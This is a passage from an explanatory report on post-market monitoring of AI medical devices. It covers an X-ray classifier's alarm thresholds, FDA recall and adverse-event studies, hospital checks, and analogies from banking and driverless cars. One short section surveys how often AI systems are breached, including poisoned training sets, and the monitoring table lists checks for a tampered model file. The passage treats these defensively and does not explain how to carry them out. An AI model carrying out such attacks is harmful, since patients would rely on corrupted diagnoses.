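|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit of 660 random images | 7 or more missed collapsed lungs | Clinical lead | Compare hospitals and scanners; hold back retraining until the cause is clear |
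| Confirmed diagnoses at one hospital | 9 or more misses in 25 cases | Clinical lead | Save the evidence; compare the images with the scanner's copies |
| Time taken to read unflagged images | Under 99% within four hours | Clinical lead | Warn the hospital; review the safety argument |
| Share of images flagged, all hospitals | Below 13.3% or above 14.7% in a month | Data science lead | Have a radiologist label the 20 most unusual images |
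| Supplier's language model | Notice of a change, or two tests in a row that show a shift | Data science lead | Keep the old version until the new one passes the release tests |
| Daily hash of the model file | Any mismatch | Security lead | Isolate the installation, save the file, then reinstall |
| New scanner, software or archive account | Any | Customer support lead | Run the fixed test images; tell the security and data science leads |
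| Monthly report from each hospital | Two missing in a row | Customer support lead | Call the hospital; list it as unmonitored |
| New attack or type of drift in research | Could plausibly reach the product | Research scanner | Try it on a copy within ten working days |
| Assumptions in the risk register | Not confirmed for 12 months | Quality manager | Check with the owner, or reassess the risk |

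If nothing is wrong, the three limits (for the audit, the single hospital and the share flagged) together produce a false alarm about once every 16 months, which is rare enough for staff to investigate each one properly. However, the plan reacts slowly to small changes. If sensitivity falls to 85%, the audit has only about a 22% chance of raising an alarm in any one month, and about a 77% chance over six months. The page should include those figures.

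### Paperwork and the burden on small firms

Critics say such plans produce documents instead of safety. For example, a British air force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and treated the work as a formality.

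An AI provider could easily do the same. The grid case study recorded a reason for setting adversarial attacks aside, and an auditor could have confirmed that the reason was on file without asking whether it was right. The Act also requires providers to keep their quality management documents available to authorities for ten years. This helps investigators, but it may discourage staff from writing down doubts that could later embarrass the company.

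A company can reduce the danger by testing the plan. Twice a year, someone could secretly blur a batch of test images or send a false notice of a supplier's change, then see whether the right person acts. The company should also remove any line that has no threshold or that nobody would act on, because a short plan that staff have practised is probably more useful than a long one that only the auditor reads.

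A company with 40 hospitals can manage this work. At two minutes per image, the monthly audit takes a radiologist 22 hours, and the research scanner adds eight or nine. Small firms get some relief from the 2026 amendment, which extends the option of a simplified quality management system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up in which a larger company holds a big stake may therefore not qualify. The Commission still has to specify which elements firms may simplify. Small firms may also use a shorter form for their technical documentation.

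These concessions reduce the amount of writing but not the number of images to label. The audit needs the same 660 images however many customers the company has, and a start-up with two hospitals receives only 1,000 a month. The start-up could label 110 a month instead, but collecting enough cases would then take six months, and it should tell both hospitals this before they rely on the product.

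## What is known about monitoring in practice

The X-ray company's plan takes radiologists' time every month, so it matters whether this kind of monitoring prevents harm. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The most complete public records cover American medical devices, because the FDA publishes recalls and reports of problems.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

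In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software repair, or a complete withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI-enabled devices with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

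About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Recalls this early suggest faults present at release more than slow drift. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and a company would normally use an update to repair a model that had drifted. Recall counts are therefore a poor measure of how often drift happens.

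Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies probably have more customers who might notice a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from nearly the same list and added safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one, but the association was much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95%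 interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either the American adverse-event database or the European notices, so an outsider watching those records would have had no warning. Some of the manufacturers may have found the fault through their own checks, in which case monitoring worked without producing a public report. Recalls were more common among devices with reports, and manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. This is weak evidence that reports lead to recalls, because a European safety notice often announces the same corrective action as the recall.

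Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Hardware can break in ways that software can't, but companies can repair software without anyone calling it a recall.

### Why adverse-event reports seldom reveal drift

Manufacturers must report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. The hypothetical X-ray classifier, working normally, would miss more than 943 cases in ten months.

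Two kinds of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more careful about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

Many reports lack the details that an investigator would need:

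| Field in the report | Missing, AI-enabled devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The 73% may be too high, because the paper's own counts of blank and "no information" entries come to 65%.)

Because the location is always missing, researchers can't use that field to check whether failures cluster at particular hospitals, such as the ten with new scanners. Manufacturers also struggle to obtain missing information. The maker of the glucose monitor reported in one case that a user had refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another that several attempts to contact the user had failed.

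Even a complete report describes only one event, while drift is a change in a rate. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. The device badly overestimates the group's risk, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because each one allows a 20% chance that the patient is healthy. None of the 943 reports could therefore reveal drift by itself, and the system has no category for reporting it.

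Under the researchers' proposal, manufacturers would report every three months on any significant change in their training data or in the conditions of use. The reports would cover only changes the manufacturer knows about, so if a hospital replaced its scanners without telling the manufacturer, the change would not be recorded.

Report counts can also mislead about severity. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but according to those reports, the deaths were unrelated to the device or not known to involve it. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure seriously hurt a patient, so the reports gave an early warning of a dangerous fault.

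*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found adverse event reports for only 36. The lack of reports for the other 655 may mean that they worked well or that nobody was checking.

### The FDA's consultation and what followed

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. The questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for closer investigation, how people use the devices, and practical barriers. The agency was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinical care. It asked respondents how they define a decline in performance, a definition the draft of EN 18286 also leaves to each provider. The FDA stated that it was not proposing a change of policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

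The American College of Radiology (ACR) was among those who replied, and stressed that each hospital should test a product locally before accepting it. A year later the FDA still had no final guidance on the subject. In its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, the agency advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). It hopes to finish the document during its 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The final version will still be a recommendation, because FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

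In August 2026 the agency asked about monitoring again, this time for devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper that FDA (2026) announced. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news item from a society for regulatory specialists.

The most concrete result so far is a contract for ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use for the FDA. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, complete results can't appear before spring 2028.

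The FDA is also funding basic research, which suggests that the work is still at an early stage. According to a Maryland Today report on the agency's project with the University of Maryland, no standardised tools or datasets exist for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

### What hospitals check

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to do both. The figures are self-reported, and a hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, could answer yes. The share that kept testing may therefore be well below 61%.

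ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) knew of an error that had reached or affected a patient. The two-thirds who had seen no errors may be more worrying. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces about 50 wrong results a month at an average hospital, so someone who has seen none in a year probably hasn't looked or hasn't been told.

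Hospitals may also be unsure who should act on a problem. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide how they would detect a failure in an AI device, and who could take it out of use, before they buy it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that someone has to decide when the device is safe to switch on again. Schabacker doubted that human review gives much protection by itself. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but it won't know how many serious errors the clinicians catch unless it checks.

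### Banks and driverless cars

Banks have monitored models for much longer. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision internationally, set a test for models that estimate trading losses. The bank uses the model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Up to four such days are acceptable, five to nine can raise the amount of capital the bank must hold, and with ten or more the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

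The rule has known error rates. A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model whose limit fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has a 44% chance of passing. The X-ray company can calculate both rates for its own audit, but it can't get ground truth as the bank does, at the end of every trading day and at almost no cost.

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks recorded far more than ten exceptions in a year. The test detected that the models were wrong, but only as the losses came in. In 2011 two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued wider guidance. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and compare predictions with outcomes throughout a model's use. Outsiders can't easily judge how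 many losses this has prevented, because banks seldom publish what their validators find.

In 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In roughly the first ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank companies, because they weren't adjusted for how many cars each company had on the road or how far people drove them. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain. As with the glucose monitor, a company that learns of more failures can look more dangerous than one that learns of few.

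Mandatory reporting gives a regulator grounds to act when a company conceals something. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

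### How often attacks happen

Studies differ widely on how common AI breaches are. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, surveyed 150 security and data science leaders for a 2024 report, and 77% said they had identified a breach of their AI in the past year. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches covered 600 organisations, and 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application. IBM also sells security services. Every organisation in its sample had suffered a data breach, so the share among all companies could be lower still.

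The difference arises partly because "breach" can cover a stolen password, a plug-in that leaks data or a poisoned training set, and only the last is an attack on the model itself. The X-ray company therefore can't use either percentage to estimate how likely someone is to alter its images. A vendor also gains when customers believe attacks are common, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

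Attacks may go uncounted because victims don't notice them, or keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid being sued. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Such organisations would probably miss a subtle attack and truthfully answer "none" in a survey. Incident databases miss these attacks too, and they don't record how many systems escaped attack, so a provider can't use them to estimate the probability of an attack for a risk register.

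### Whether monitoring helps

The studies above don't compare products or hospitals that monitor with similar ones that don't, so they can't show how much harm monitoring prevents. A simple comparison of recall rates would be unfair to companies that monitor, because they find more faults. For most devices, researchers also haven't measured the benefit that drift might reduce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search for published studies and registered trials that found only three devices evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

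A randomised trial would give the best evidence, but it would have to be large. If one hospital in ten suffers harmful drift each year, and a one-year trial assigned 50 hospitals to monthly audits and 50 to normal practice, there would be only about five cases in each group, too few for a reliable comparison. Researchers could instead plant faults in copies of the product and measure how long each group took to find them, though this wouldn't show how often real faults occur.

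Individual cases show that monitoring can work. Clalit's monitoring found the shift in its blood-test data before anyone had reported harm. In an older example, Australia's national joint registry reported in 2007 that patients with one metal hip, DePuy's ASR, needed repeat surgery unusually often. The registry could detect this because it recorded almost every hip replacement in the country, so it had data on how many patients had the implant as well as how many had trouble with it. DePuy didn't withdraw the hip in Australia until late 2009, and it recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010.

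Such successes are a biased sample, because a company has more reason to publicise a fault it caught than one it missed. Monitoring fails for familiar reasons: diagnoses arrive late or are not shared outside the hospital, several people could act but each expects another to, and staff stop responding to alarms. The Michigan nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts were an early sign of this last problem.

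The time monitoring takes is another obstacle. Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2022 that auditing two predictive models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours of work, spread over eight to ten months. A hospital with dozens of models could hardly repeat that for each one every year.

The X-ray company can estimate how much radiologist time its audit takes for each miss it prevents. Suppose that once every three years something like the new scanners causes 50 extra misses a month, and that without an audit nobody would notice for a year. Each monthly audit has a 22% chance of detecting a fall of this size, so detection takes about four and a half months on average, and the audit prevents roughly 375 misses. Three years of audits take about 790 hours of radiologists' time, or about two hours for each miss prevented, not counting time spent on false alarms.

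Spending two hours to prevent a dangerous delay may be reasonable, though many of these patients would have received their diagnosis later the same day anyway. For a company with four hospitals, the same audit would prevent about a tenth as many misses and take around 21 hours for each one prevented. Small providers would therefore gain the most from sharing the work, for example by pooling audits with other companies or using labels hospitals already produce for their own quality checks.
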